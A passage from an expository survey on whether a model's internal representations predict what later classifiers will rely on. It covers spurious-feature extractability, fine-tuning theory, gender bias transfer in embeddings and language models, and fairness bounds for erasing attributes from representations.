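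They first tried this on strings of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the spurious feature. When the target was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect as a 2, counterexamples in 0.1 percent of the training data were enough for a small recurrent network to stop using the 2. When the target was whether the first number equals the last, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

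For the main experiment, they wrote grammars to generate English sentences for 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both. Replacing "wound" with "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but keeps the spurious feature. They started with 2,000 sentences that had both features or neither, added counterexamples at rates from 0 to 50 percent, and recorded the lowest rate at which the fine-tuned model became almost perfect.

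| Model | Rank correlation between MDL(s)/MDL(t) and the counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| Recurrent network on GloVe word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed to use it. Where the target was clearly easier, models used it with no counterexamples. In most cases the ratio of the two features' MDLs predicted the outcome better than either MDL alone, so predicting whether a model will use a desirable feature requires knowing how easy that feature is to extract compared with its competitors.

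This is good evidence that ease of learning predicts reliance, but weaker evidence about reading a representation. Lovering and colleagues computed the MDL by training all of the model's parameters. The MDL therefore measures how fast the pretrained model learns a feature, which is already close to what it is meant to predict. They also knew both features beforehand and could generate sentences that separated them. Rank correlations over 20 pairs indicate which pairs will need more counterexamples, but they don't give a threshold for a new pair.

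Lovering and colleagues did not establish that extractability causes reliance. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) comes closer by comparing different starting networks on the same task. For a network trained from random weights to tell dogs from cats, an added shortcut was easier to pick up than the animals, and the network depended on the shortcut. For the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, the animals were easier to pick up, and the network depended more on them. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) similarly found that early layers trained on clean data push the final layers towards core features.

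None of this justifies inferring what a finished classifier uses from how easily features can be extracted from it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) applied the same kind of MDL measure to models after training meant to stop them from relying on cues such as word overlap and negation. It found that the cues had become easier to extract. An auditor who took this as a sign of greater reliance would have judged the training a failure without checking the models' decisions.

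### Rewards instead of labels

Developers now shape language models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text and receives a score for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment in this setting with GPT-2, which continued the openings of film reviews. The model received a reward for positive text if the prompt had the target feature and for negative text otherwise.

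| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Opening dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Three easier targets | Various | 1.33 to 5.64 | None |

Extractability predicts this order. But "needed" here means needed for high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature, where the correct response is negative text. A model that always writes negative text would also get high reward on these prompts. With many counterexamples, reward on the spaces task fell sharply for prompts with both features, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned to always write negative text. On prompts with only the target feature, which never appeared in training, more counterexamples helped in the rating task but mostly not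 in the others. The results are therefore better evidence of when a policy drops a shortcut than of what it adopts instead. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs that failed to learn a good policy.

The language models in both studies date from 2018 and 2019, and each experiment tested only two competing features. People now often give a model a new task by putting examples in its prompt, without changing any weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that extending extractability to that case is not straightforward.

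### A theory of fine-tuning

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derive the preference mathematically for a very simple network. The network multiplies each input feature d by a hidden weight and an output weight, and the product of the two weights is the feature's effective coefficient β_d. Pretraining leaves larger hidden weights on the features it used. The researchers then reset the output weights and fine-tune both layers on the new task.

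When the new data are too few to determine the coefficients, many settings fit them perfectly. Anguita and colleagues prove that fine-tuning arrives at the one that minimizes a penalty, and that the penalty depends on the coefficients b_d from pretraining and on the scale of the initial weights. In one limiting case it is

Σ β_d² / |b_d|,

which makes a feature cheap to use if pretraining relied on it heavily. Take two features that always agree in the new data, with pretraining coefficients 9 and 1. Minimizing β₁²/9 + β₂² subject to β₁ + β₂ = 1 gives 0.9 and 0.1, the same split that the head on (3e, f) arrived at.

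With large initial weights, or large reset output weights, the penalty instead becomes Σ β_d². The split is then even, and pretraining has no effect on it. In a third limit the penalty is Σ |β_d|, which favours solutions with few active features regardless of pretraining. This penalty is the same however the total coefficient is divided between two equivalent features, so it doesn't favour any particular split. Networks can also fall between these limits, reusing old features with some bias towards using few of them, but Anguita and colleagues show that no choice of initial weights gives both tendencies at full strength.

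The relative size of the initial weights in the two layers affects the hidden weights, and through them what fine-tuning will favour, but not which function the network learns in pretraining. Two pretrained networks can therefore give identical outputs and still generalize differently after the same fine-tuning. By inspecting the hidden weights, an auditor can learn things about a network's future decisions that no test of its present decisions could reveal.

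The researchers tested the theory on a ResNet-18, pretraining it on 98 classes of small images and fine-tuning it on the remaining two, over fifty random splits. As predicted, accuracy on the new classes rose when the early layers started with smaller weights and fell when all layers started with larger weights, although the order of individual settings was not always consistent. The tests measured accuracy, not which of two competing features the network used, and the researchers could not control how many features the old and new tasks shared. The theory offers a mechanism for the link between strength and reliance, but the direct evidence still comes from the experiments with known features.

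### What a forecast needs from the new data

None of these methods predicts reliance from the representation alone.

| Work | What it measures before the new training | What it must know about the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen | How well probes read each feature from the untrained network | How reliably each feature predicts the label |
| Lovering and colleagues | MDL of each feature in the pretrained model | Which features compete, and the rate of counterexamples |
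| Cruz and colleagues | The same | The same, with a reward in place of labels |
| Anguita and colleagues | Pretraining coefficients and weight scales | Number of examples, number of features the task uses, and overlap with the old task |

The entries in the last column can change the outcome. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that image classifiers relied mostly on the object when a background or colour shortcut was weakly correlated with the label, and increasingly on the shortcut as the correlation rose. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) fine-tuned medical vision models on two collections of eye images. On PAPILA, a small set in which disease and age are correlated, fine-tuning barely changed overall performance but more than doubled the drop in performance after matching for age. On the larger ODIR-5K, overall performance rose considerably and the drop stayed about the same. The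 collections differ in both size and how well age predicts disease, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

People who publish a pretrained network seldom know what data others will train on, but they can measure which features are easy to extract. They can then warn that a classifier will probably rely on those features if its training data don't separate them from the alternatives. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) finds no consensus on what makes a feature easy to extract. Some researchers judge by how few parameters a model needs to learn the feature, others by how well a linear probe can predict it before training.

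### Computing on data that look like noise

In the first network, the hard feature explained about 5 percent of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues ask how far such a mismatch could go, and take homomorphic encryption as the extreme case. This is a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data it cannot read. As *nGraph-HE* (2018) describes it, a user encrypts x as E(x), an untrusted machine applies a function g, and the user decrypts the result, with

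D(g(E(x))) = f(x).

The machine has carried out the computation f without access to x or to the answer.

A toy version can compute the parity feature. Take the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, which have parity 1. Encrypt each by adding a random key bit modulo 2. With the keys 1, 1, 0, 1, the encrypted bits are 0, 1, 1, 0, which have parity 0. Adding the parity of the keys, 1, recovers the original parity. If the keys are fresh and random each time, the encrypted bits are random too, and a probe given only those bits can predict the parity no better than chance.

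This toy example supports only addition. *Crypto-Nets* (2014) credits Craig Gentry with the first scheme, in 2009, that also allows unlimited multiplication. Together, the two operations suffice for any computation, and every intermediate result stays encrypted. *A review of homomorphic encryption and software tools* (2015) explains that the security of practical schemes depends on how hard it is to recover the message without the secret key, so the information may be present but infeasible to extract. So even if every probe fails to find a feature, that does not, in general, prove that a system doesn't use it.

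The example is much weaker as a model of what trained networks do. Nobody has to design a network's representations to be unreadable, and doing so takes a lot of computing resources. In the schemes that *Crypto-Nets* considers, computing time and the length of the encrypted data grow with the number of operations, and *An End-to-End Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Network* (2025) still lists heavy computation as a problem. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such demands may be one reason why learning systems tend towards simpler formats. In their own networks, linear directions explained most of the variance and were enough to flip the outputs.

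A network also differs from the untrusted machine because it has to produce a readable answer. So the consumer must contain whatever decrypts the representation, and an auditor who has the consumer's weights has the key, though it may be hard to recognize.

A mild version of this encryption would take little computation. Suppose a layer carries the encrypted parity and the parity of the keys as two separate numbers. Each number on its own is random and independent of the hard feature, so the feature explains 0 percent of the layer's variance and no linear probe can recover it. A consumer with one small hidden layer can recover it exactly by taking the exclusive-or of the two numbers. If the layer also carried an easy feature, and someone trained a new linear head on it to predict a label that both features predict, the head could use only the easy one.

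## Gender bias in text representations and in the classifiers built on them

Language models, and the word vectors that came before them, learn stereotypes from text, such as an association of nurses with women and surgeons with men. Researchers call a bias intrinsic when they measure it in a model or its representations without reference to a task, and extrinsic when they measure it in how well a system performs a task for different groups. Much of the work on reducing intrinsic bias assumed that extrinsic bias would fall with it. In the experiments on easy and hard features, the strength of a feature in the representation was a fair guide to whether a new classifier would use it. Gender bias is a harder case because the classifier's own training data usually contain the same stereotypes, so a biased decision can come from the representation, the training data or both.

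### A score for the vectors and a score for the decisions

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual intrinsic score for such vectors is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It needs two equal-sized sets of target words, T₁ and T₂, for example stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs. It also needs two sets of attribute words, A₁ and A₂, for example male and female words. Each target word t gets an association

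s(t) = (mean of cos(t, a) over a in A₁) − (mean of cos(t, a) over a in A₂),

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

d = (mean of s over T₁ − mean of s over T₂) / (standard deviation of s over all targets).

Suppose "physician" has an average cosine of 0.35 with the male words and 0.25 with the female words, so its association is 0.10. Suppose also that the associations of "carpenter", "secretary" and "nurse" are 0.20, −0.10 and −0.20. The mean is 0.15 for "physician" and "carpenter" and −0.15 for "secretary" and "nurse", and the standard deviation across all four is about 0.158. The effect size d is therefore about 0.30/0.158 ≈ 1.90, close to the maximum of 2. If every association were half as strong, d would still be 1.90, because its numerator and denominator would both halve. The effect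 size thus measures how cleanly the two sets of jobs separate but not how strong the associations are, although a classifier that takes the vectors as input could well respond to that strength.

Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that word vectors reproduce the results of a psychological test of implicit associations. Other researchers later used it to predict harm. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with WEAT's results, citing a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

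Extrinsic scores compare error rates between groups. Recall is the share of true cases that a system finds, and precision is the share of its positive answers that are correct. If a detector finds 80 of 100 hateful tweets aimed at men and 70 of 100 aimed at women, the recall gap is 10 points. Both kinds of error matter because false positives censor harmless tweets and false negatives let abuse through.

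Another common test is coreference resolution, the task of working out which noun a pronoun refers to. The WinoBias dataset contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and the same sentence with "she". The pronoun refers to the physician both times. A system that does better on the first version than the second is relying on a stereotype, and the difference in performance is the bias score.

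### Frozen word vectors

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues counted 34 papers since January of that year that used WEAT or its sentence-level version. They knew of no research confirming that a lower score led to fairer applications, so they changed the bias in the vectors and observed the effect on the decisions.

The researchers trained embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText. FastText builds a word's vector partly from vectors for fragments of its spelling. The researchers lowered or raised the bias in two ways. Before training, they removed some stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", to reduce bias, or some counter-stereotypical ones to increase it. This removed less than 5 percent of the text. After training, they used Attract-Repel, an algorithm that moves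 chosen pairs of words together or apart. To reduce bias, it moved "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst".

The researchers froze each embedding and trained a new network on it, either a coreference system or a hate speech classifier. For the English hate speech test, they labelled ten thousand tweets by hand according to whether the target was male, female or neither. The Spanish data already had labels for abuse of women and of migrants. The existing Spanish WEAT was a literal translation in which nearly all the nouns for science and art were grammatically feminine. Nouns that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the researchers rebalanced the lists. They also wrote a new test for bias against migrants.

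| Task and bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive correlation for precision and recall | No significant correlation |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision | Positive for recall, only after thinning the text |

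No relationship held across all the conditions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected the clearest result for coreference, because the WEAT lists and WinoBias both use career words. Moving female words closer to career words also directly helps a system link "she" to a job. They had fewer data points for Spanish and thought its one positive correlation was probably noise.

The English hate speech results are worse for WEAT than the lack of an overall correlation suggests. When the researchers adjusted the vectors with Attract-Repel, the WEAT score and the recall gap tended to rise and fall together, but when they thinned the training text, the two tended to move in opposite directions. These trends cancelled out in the combined data. The task and the classifier's architecture were the same, so the effect of a given change in WEAT depended on how the researchers had produced it. Even before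 any modification, classifiers built on the two kinds of embedding had opposite biases. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, and with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

### Measuring the same stereotype twice

The correlations may have been weak because the two scores measured different stereotypes. One of the WEAT lists compares words for mathematics with words for the arts, while WinoBias is about jobs. An embedding could link mathematics with men without linking carpentry with men. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the extrinsic tests. For WinoBias, they used its stereotypically male and female jobs and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". They made 45 embeddings by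 varying the strength of the same two methods, and computed rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1, which combines the two.

| Extrinsic test | WEAT with words from the test | WEAT with the original lists |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, word2vec | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.16 to 0.11 |
| WinoBias, fastText | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech, gender, both algorithms | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

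WEAT scores predicted the embeddings' ranking on WinoBias well when the two used matching words. With the original lists, there was not even the moderate correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found for word2vec.

However, Katô and Miyao also used the matching words to modify the embeddings, so they changed the manipulation along with the measurement. Their high correlations come from embeddings in which they deliberately moved the job words that WinoBias tests. This shows that WEAT can track a decision when the vectors that change belong to the words the decision depends on. It doesn't show how well WEAT would compare embeddings that differ in ways nobody chose.

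Even when intrinsic and extrinsic bias scores correlate highly, a system can be biased when its embedding scores zero. Katô and Miyao found that an embedding with a WEAT of 0 still gave an F1 gap of around 0.1 on WinoBias, and they warn against replacing the extrinsic test with the intrinsic one. The remaining gap may come from the coreference system's own training text, which it learns from in addition to the vectors.

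Matching the words did not help much with hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. The classifier has to label a whole message, whereas a coreference system links one job to one pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures. Katô and Miyao also found weak correlations for racial bias in hate speech detection.

Other intrinsic measures may do better. In the thesis *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, Goldfarb-Tarrant (2024) reports that information-theoretic probing, which includes minimum description length, predicted bias in later tasks and was robust to modelling choices. This finding needs some care because, as with word overlap, training meant to reduce reliance on a cue can make the cue easier to extract. Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that document retrieval systems strongly represent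 gender, but that bias on question-answering benchmarks came from the queries or the document collections, not the representations.

### Fine-tuning a debiased model

The vectors stayed fixed in these experiments. In fine-tuning, by contrast, the new data can overwrite what the model learned before. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that stereotypes from pretraining survive fine-tuning and cause harm in the new task. They tested it on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

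The first task was to predict people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies covering 28 occupations. The pronouns were removed, although words such as "mother" remained. The extrinsic score was the ratio, within each occupation, of the share of she/her biographies the classifier got right to the share of he/him biographies it got right. The intrinsic score was the gap between the log probabilities of "she" and "he" in templates such as "she is a nurse", after correcting for how probable each pronoun was when the occupation was hidden. The second task was to detect toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The extrinsic score was how often the classifier flagged harmless comments that mentioned terms such as "gay" or "Muslim", and the intrinsic score was the negativity of the model's own completions of sentences about people described by such terms.

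Before fine-tuning, Steed and colleagues altered the model in several ways. They added random noise to its word embeddings, or replaced all its weights with random ones, so that it had no pretraining. For the occupation task, they also applied a debiasing method that estimates directions v₁, …, v_k associated with gender and subtracts the part of a vector along them:

h̃ = h − γ Σ ⟨h, v_j⟩ v_j.

Setting γ = 1 removes the component entirely. A later section covers what this kind of erasure guarantees. They used values up to γ = 50, which by this formula multiplies each component by −49.

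Debiasing lowered the intrinsic score as intended but had hardly any effect on the fine-tuned classifier. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to classify a surgeon's biography correctly if the surgeon used he/him pronouns. Across occupations, the extrinsic bias at γ = 50 correlated at 0.96 with the extrinsic bias without debiasing. The sizes of the gaps also stayed mostly constant, which the correlation alone doesn't establish, since halving the bias in every occupation would give a correlation of 1.

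The version without pretraining is more informative because it removes every association the model had learned. Accuracy fell from 86.3 to 80.4 percent, and the new pattern of intrinsic bias was unrelated to the old one (correlation −0.08). After fine-tuning, the extrinsic bias still correlated at 0.93 with that of the pretrained model, so fine-tuning on the biographies was enough to produce nearly the same pattern. On the toxicity task, removing pretraining or adding noise modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink.

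### Why rebalancing the data did not help

Intrinsic and extrinsic bias were nevertheless correlated in the unmodified model, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected that both biases came from the same cultural patterns, which appear in the pretraining text and in the fine-tuning data. They fitted a regression that predicted extrinsic bias from intrinsic bias and a simple statistic of the fine-tuning data, which for biographies was the share of she/her biographies in each occupation.

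In this regression, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of she/her biographies was associated with a 6.5 percent higher ratio. A 0.3 decrease in the intrinsic gap, the reduction debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent. In the unmodified model, intrinsic bias alone explained about 3 percent of the variance. Adding the share of she/her biographies raised this to 50 percent and changed the coefficient on intrinsic bias from 0.043 to −0.068, so the original correlation was no reason to expect that reducing intrinsic bias would help.

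The fine-tuning data clearly matter for toxicity too, but it is less clear that they account for the correlation. The data statistic in this task was the share of an identity term's mentions that were toxic, and it again had the larger effect. But adding it barely changed the coefficient on intrinsic bias, from 0.57 to 0.59. With a second intrinsic score, the coefficient fell from 0.40 to 0.29 and was no longer statistically significant.

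If the data explain the bias, changing the data should reduce it. Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers with each set of pronouns. The resulting bias correlated with the original at 0.94. They point out that the share of she/her biographies is only a proxy. Equalizing it does not alter the sentences, so any difference in how the biographies describe the work of male and female surgeons remains. The regression coefficient describes differences between occupations, so the researchers could not use it to predict the effect of changing the share within one.

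For toxicity, they deleted comments that mentioned identity terms, both with the pretrained model and with a randomly initialized one. The table gives the correlation between the resulting bias and the bias of the ordinary fine-tuned model.

| Comments deleted from the fine-tuning data | Pretrained | Not pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reference | 0.64 |
| Toxic comments with identity terms | 0.99 | −0.11 |
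| All comments with identity terms | 0.93 | 0.09 |

Deleting the comments had little effect by itself, and removing pretraining left a good part of the correlation. The correlation disappeared only when both changes were made. Either source of bias can produce much of the correlation when the other is missing, so changing only one can make it look unimportant. The results support the paper's title, that upstream mitigation is not enough, better than the stronger claim that pretrained bias has no effect. The pretrained model classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic, which Steed and colleagues trace to how people use the word on the web.

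Pretraining can undermine a correction to the data, but bias can also persist without it. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reweighted examples in sentence-pair tasks to weaken the link between particular words and labels. Fine-tuned RoBERTa models still showed strong evidence of bias on two of the datasets. On a third, only the models trained from scratch did, so pretraining could not have caused their bias.

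### Biases that the new data do not reach

Experiments on images give a clearer account of when a bias survives. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start with a linear classifier that has weights w. When it trains on an input x with label y, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

(σ(w·x) − y) x,

where σ turns the score into a probability. Every update is a multiple of some training input. If no input in the new data has a component in a given direction, the weight in that direction never changes. Suppose the original weights are (1, 2) and the second number is 0 in all the new data. Training can change the first weight, but a later input whose second number is 1 will still have 2 added to its score.

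They tested this by adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, pretraining a ResNet-18 on them, and adapting it to new datasets without squares. Adding the square to test images then caused errors across a range of tasks. The effect was larger when they retrained only the last layer than when they fine-tuned the whole network. Most other architectures were less affected under full fine-tuning.

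Next they put squares in the new data too, spread evenly across the classes. This removed the bias under full fine-tuning but not when they retrained only the last layer. Training a new last layer on balanced data therefore does not always remove the effect of an unwanted feature, and it worked less well here than the gains on Waterbirds might suggest.

Gender bias also carried over from pretraining in an experiment by Salman and colleagues. They pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones on photographs in which most of the men were old and most of the women young. They then adapted it to photographs of women only, half old and half young. The adapted network was still more likely to classify a man as old, whether they had retrained only the last layer or the whole network. When they retrained only the last layer, adding men of both ages to the new data did not remove the bias.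 Biases that nobody had deliberately introduced also carried over. Networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet were sensitive to a chain-link pattern laid over images from a new task, while networks trained only on that task were not.

This fits the toxicity results. Deleting every comment that mentions "gay" leaves little information about the word in the fine-tuning data, so the pretrained association can remain, much as the weight did in the linear example. In the biographies, by contrast, signs of gender appear alongside the occupations throughout the training data, so training can overwrite earlier associations. The linear argument is only a guide to a deep network, where all inputs share the same weights.

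It is harder to explain why balancing worked for the yellow squares but not for the biographies. A likely reason is that a square is a single cue that a researcher can distribute evenly, while a person's gender shows in many small differences of wording. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) also found that fine-tuned image models can inherit bias, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct it.

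### Debiasing that lasts

Some language experiments found that reducing bias in an encoder also reduces bias in classifiers later built on it. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task with a bias-reduction method, discarded the head, and fine-tuned the encoder on another task without that method. For hate speech, the method removes a group's name from a sentence, measures how much the prediction changes, and penalizes large changes. They then tested the final classifiers on 25,000 harmless newspaper sentences that mention groups such as Muslims.

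| First task → second task | Second task only | Both, no debiasing | Both, debiasing in the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab posts → Stormfront posts, accuracy on news | 73.1% | 77.0% | 81.2% |
| Stormfront posts → Gab posts, accuracy on news | 72.1% | 66.7% | 75.3% |
| Biographies → coreference, WinoBias gap in F1 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

Accuracy varied by as much as 10 points between runs in some of these settings, so the smaller differences mean little. Debiasing the first task helped with hate speech, but for gender it undid only part of the harm from training on biographies, and the gap remained larger than without that training.

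Jin and colleagues' result probably differs from that of Steed and colleagues because the debiasing changed different parts of the model. Subtracting directions from word vectors removes an association but leaves the later layers unchanged. Jin and colleagues' penalty acts on the prediction, so it trains the whole encoder to give group names little influence on decisions about hate speech. The second task required nearly the same decision, and Jin and colleagues found that the names' influence started low in the second round of training and stayed low.

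Preserving a debiased representation exactly did not guarantee less biased decisions. Freezing the debiased encoder so that it could not change raised accuracy on the news sentences from 75.3 to 84.5 percent in one direction but lowered it from 81.2 to 64.6 percent in the other. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder is less flexible and so encourages reliance on simple, spurious cues.

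Experiments on newer and larger models give more support for early debiasing. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) worked with Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3. They asked each model questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and trained it to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities, with a penalty for changing its answers to neutral prompts. They then used the models to make predictions from people's credit, employment and income records. The decisions became fairer in most settings, both when a separate classifier used the model's features and when they fine-tuned the model itself. They chose the final versions by accuracy alone, so the gain did not come from picking the fairest one. As in Katô and Miyao's study, the intervention and the decisions concerned closely related stereotypes. Arzaghi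 and colleagues also retrained the model's weights, so their results are better evidence about changing a model early than about reading its representations.

### Prompting, and what the correlations compare

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, compared the biases of four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families, before and after prompting, which adapts a model without changing its weights. In both cases, they computed how much more often the model chose each of 40 occupations in WinoBias when the sentence contained a male pronoun than when it contained a female one. For the intrinsic score, they counted the occupation to which the model gave the higher probability as the next words as its choice. For the extrinsic score, they used its answer to a multiple-choice question.

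The two had a correlation of at least 0.94 across occupations in every model. Even so, a simple prompt cut the average size of the bias score in the largest Llama model from 22.0 percent to 9.9 percent, while the correlation stayed at 0.94. The intrinsic score was a good predictor of which jobs the model would associate with men, but a poor predictor of how strongly.

A different prompt could reverse the pattern. When the researchers began each question with a statement that contradicted stereotypes, such as "all flutists are men and all drummers are women", the correlation became −0.62 in the smaller Llama model and −0.80 in the larger one. In Falcon it stayed at 0.87. The weights had not changed, so a complete record of the Llama models' biases under ordinary conditions would have predicted the wrong direction for many jobs.

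Sivakumar and colleagues present their results as a contradiction of the earlier work, but part of the disagreement comes from what the correlations compare.

| Work | Each data point is | A high correlation shows that |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues; Katô and Miyao | One version of an embedding | Changing the intrinsic score goes with a change in the decisions |
| Steed and colleagues, after an intervention | One occupation or identity term | The pattern of biased decisions survived the intervention |
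| Sivakumar and colleagues | One occupation in one run of a model | Two ways of questioning the model reveal the same pattern |

The 0.96 that Steed and colleagues found is evidence against the bias transfer hypothesis, because the decisions stayed the same when the representation changed. The 0.94 that Sivakumar and colleagues found supports the hypothesis only in the weaker sense that the two biases occur together, and the researchers explicitly make no causal claim. By that weaker standard, RoBERTa also showed some transfer before any intervention, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.59.

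The word "intrinsic" also refers to different kinds of score. WEAT uses only the vectors, not the network that consumes them. Sivakumar and colleagues compute the score they call intrinsic from the probabilities that the finished model gives to words, and the same layers produce both those probabilities and the answers to the prompts. Because the consumer already contributes to this score, close agreement is much less surprising than it would be for a score computed from the vectors alone.

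## Erasing an attribute from an embedding: what holds for every later classifier

Steed and colleagues subtracted gender directions from a language model's word embeddings, but the classifier they then fine-tuned was about as biased as before, because fine-tuning could rebuild whatever the subtraction had removed. If someone instead removes every trace of an attribute from a representation, freezes the representation, and gives later classifiers nothing else to work with, none of those classifiers can make decisions that depend on the attribute, no matter how they work or who trains them. This is the best case for judging a system by its representation alone. In practice, erasure usually leaves traces of the attribute, because the common methods remove only what a linear model can detect.

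### Absent information

Call the attribute Z, the representation R and the consumer's decision f(R). According to the data processing inequality, the decision carries no more information about the attribute than the representation does:

I(Z; f(R)) ≤ I(Z; R).

The proof is short. The information that R and f(R) jointly carry about Z breaks down in two ways,

I(Z; R) + I(Z; f(R) | R) = I(Z; f(R)) + I(Z; R | f(R)).

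The second term is 0, because once R is known, a decision that depends only on R adds no information about Z. The last term cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. If I(Z; R) = 0, the decision is independent of Z. This holds whether the consumer is a linear head, a deep network or a person who wants to discriminate. It also holds if the consumer makes random choices, as long as the randomness has nothing to do with Z.

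McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, propose a system of oversight that relies on this. A data producer, such as a credit bureau, cleans the records. A data user, such as a bank, makes its decisions using only the cleaned records. A regulator checks the cleaning but doesn't have to inspect the bank's model.

### How far acceptance rates can differ

Real erasure leaves traces, so it helps to have a bound that depends on how much remains. Let p₁(r) and p₀(r) be the probabilities that members of the two groups have the representation r. The total variation distance between the groups is

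TV = ½ Σ |p₁(r) − p₀(r)|.

If a consumer accepts people who have the representation r with probability a(r), the groups' acceptance rates differ by

Σ a(r) (p₁(r) − p₀(r)).

This sum is largest, and equals TV, when the consumer accepts exactly those people for whom p₁(r) > p₀(r). So if TV is 0.05, no classifier's acceptance rates can differ by more than 5 percentage points between the two groups. Suppose R has three values, which occur in 30, 50 and 20 percent of one group and in 25, 50 and 25 percent of the other. Accepting only the first value gives rates of 30 and 25 percent, accepting the first two gives 80 and 75 percent, and no rule gives a larger gap.

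McNamara and colleagues write the same bound as 1 − 2B, where B is the lowest balanced error rate (the average of the two groups' error rates) that anyone could achieve when guessing the group from R. A TV of 0.05 corresponds to a B of 0.475. One probe could therefore establish the bound for every later classifier that uses R, provided it was the best possible probe.

A probe used in practice may be a poor one. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) criticizes earlier work for treating a network's failure to predict the attribute as evidence of fairness, since a probe's performance gives only a lower bound on the remaining information. McNamara and colleagues add that a data user who cares only about accuracy has an incentive to choose a weak learner, because a weak learner makes the cleaning look better than it is. Their own figures for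 the worst gap, from experiments on census and criminal justice records, are also estimates, because they come from training a small neural network.

They derive a second bound from the information in bits. If the groups are equally large, as little as 0.01 bits of information about group membership allows a gap of almost 12 percentage points. A yes-or-no value that is "yes" for 55.9 percent of one group and 44.1 percent of the other carries this much information, and a consumer that accepts everyone with a "yes" produces the gap.

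A small difference in acceptance rates can also be a large ratio. With a TV of 0.05, a classifier might accept 5 percent of one group and nobody from the other. Ratios matter in American employment law, where a rule of thumb checks whether one group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of another's. Bounding the ratio requires a limit on how accurately any single value of R can predict group membership. If the groups are equally large and no value of R makes either group more than 55 percent probable, the lower acceptance rate is at least 0.45/0.55, or about 82 percent, of the higher one.

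These guarantees restrict honest users as well as hostile ones. *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (2019), a later version of the same work, calls the resulting loss the "cost of mistrust". A trusted bank with the full records could choose the best compromise between accuracy and equal acceptance for its own task, but a bank that sees only cleaned records must accept one that someone else chose without knowing the task.

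### New applicants and second sources

The guarantee holds for the population in which p₁ and p₀ were measured. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove that for any classifier that does not give everyone the same answer, there is some population in which its acceptance rates differ between groups by more than 90 percentage points.

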